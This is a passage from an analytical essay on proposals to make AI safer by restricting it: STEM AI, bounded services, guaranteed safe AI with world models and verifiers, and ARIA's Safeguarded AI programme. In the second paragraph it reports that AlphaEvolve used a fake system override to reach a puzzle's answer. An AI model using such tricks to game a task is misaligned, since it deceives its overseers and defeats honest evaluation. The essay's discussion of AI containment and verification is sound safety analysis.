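Some proposals would make powerful AI safer by confining it to technical subjects. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger describes one, called STEM AI, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use tools that inspect its internal workings to make sure it wasn't considering anything else.

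Besides the limits on expression, score and reach, there can be a limit on what the system knows. A model that knows little about people should be worse at deceiving them. AlphaZero is an extreme example, since its training contained nothing about people. AlphaEvolve, by contrast, used a fake system override to get the right answer to the puzzle with three guards, a trick that only makes sense with knowledge of how people give instructions to language models.

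Hubinger raises serious objections to the proposal himself. A model that deals only with technical problems might still build another model that deals with the outside world. For instance, it could answer an engineering question with a program that learns about people when someone runs it. STEM AI also could not help researchers make other AI systems safe, because that work involves thinking about people. It might even make matters worse by producing technology that makes advanced AI easier to build but no safer.

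On the other side, Hubinger points out that purely technical advances could bring enormous benefits, perhaps enough to make more general systems unnecessary for a while. The record since 2020 partly supports his optimism about technical problems, but gives less support to the idea of training only on such problems. AlphaEvolve benefits from the strongest general language models, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved six open problems in Wang and colleagues' test, is also a general model. Developers who left everything about people out of the training data would lose much of what these systems use.

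Hubinger also considers systems that learn a single task from human feedback and halt when they meet a situation too unlike their training. Such a rule could block discoveries. A detector trained on ordinary human games might well have halted AlphaGo at move 37. Alerting a person would be better than halting, if that person can tell a brilliant move from a bad one. During the match in Seoul, neither the commentators nor AlphaGo's own team could do so at first.

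Hubinger points to Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) on the question of whether people need general systems at all. Drexler argues that advanced AI could consist of many services, each with a bounded task and bounded resources, instead of a single agent with broad goals. AlphaDev already resembles such a service, since it receives a specification, runs for up to two days and returns a routine.

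The main difficulty is that people combine services, and a limit on each one doesn't automatically limit the whole. Sheth and colleagues make the same point about open-ended systems with many parts, which can behave badly together even if each part behaves well. Developers have also built general agents and connected them to accounts and tools, as OpenClaw's users do. Drexler could rightly reply that this was a choice and that bounded services are still possible, but those services improve safety only where people use them.

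### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose limiting an AI system's effects instead of the subjects it can work on. Their approach, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or at least a reliable bound on the probability of failure. The AI can remain a black box as long as the verifier can show that its outputs meet the specification.

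They use bridge engineering to explain the attraction. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. They argue that testing alone can't give similar confidence in a powerful AI system, because testers may miss the cases that matter.

A proof about a world model is only as good as the model. Suppose that the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. If the system provably meets the specification for n steps in the model, it does so in the real world with a probability of at least

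(1 − ε)^n

With ε equal to one in a million, the guaranteed minimum is 99.9 per cent for 1,000 steps but only about 37 per cent for a million. The system may do much better, but the guarantee becomes weak over long runs unless the model is extremely accurate. An open-ended search is meant to run for a long time and to reach unfamiliar situations, where ε is hardest to estimate.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. They say that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions, which a world model at least makes explicit. Both points are good. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough.

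That last argument is weaker, because an attacker can succeed with much less knowledge than a defender needs. The adversary that beat KataGo was a poor player but needed only one weakness, while a proof that KataGo was safe from such attacks would have had to cover every position the attacks could lead to. Likewise, an AI could find one workable dangerous plan even if no one had a model good enough to rule out all the others.

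The proposal also includes a system that closely resembles the narrow cases. An AI agent would interact only with a theorem prover, a program that checks formal proofs, and could do nothing except add proved facts to a library. It would learn from texts on mathematics and computer science and would never take actions that meaningfully affected the outside world. Such an agent could do much of the work of verifying other systems. Its proofs would be easy to trust because a few hundred lines of code can check them, even if nobody understands them.

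This is one of the most promising uses of a formal boundary, since the product people want is itself a proof. But it has two weaknesses. The library could contain harmful facts, such as a fast method for factoring large numbers, with a proof that it works. The agent is also less isolated than it first appears, because Dalrymple and colleagues' plan for building it uses language models to organise the literature and translate it into formal statements. They place the organising model at a level whose definition includes systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Developers would have to contain these language models as well.

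Dalrymple and colleagues also list smaller goals that need no general definition of harm, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make the pathogens on a given list. This restricts the machine that turns designs into physical things, but not the search for designs. It works for anything on the list, because the list is exact even if the definition of "harm" is not. But the list would not include a truly novel danger, and open-ended search is meant to find novel things.

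*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models that people can also analyse formally, and cites methods for measuring how far a simplified model departs from the original. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews 163 works and warns that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe. Errors can also enter through what the system observes or remembers, or through how it evaluates or carries out a plan, and they can persist when the system learns from the results.

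Dalrymple's own programme, Safeguarded AI, funded by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has moved away from specialised AI. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the agency would no longer invest in specialised AI systems that use the programme's mathematical tools, because general systems had improved so quickly that it expected to achieve more by developing the tools themselves. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists one of the programme's technical areas as cancelled. ARIA now plans to apply the tools to cybersecurity, with Nora Ammann as programme director and Dalrymple as an adviser.

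The change suggests that a specialised system must compete with general systems that improve while people are still building the specialised one. It doesn't show that guarantees are impossible, and ARIA says it still believes in the original vision. Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, because some of its requirements are nearly as exact as the rules of a game. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a machine that nobody can log into without the right credentials.
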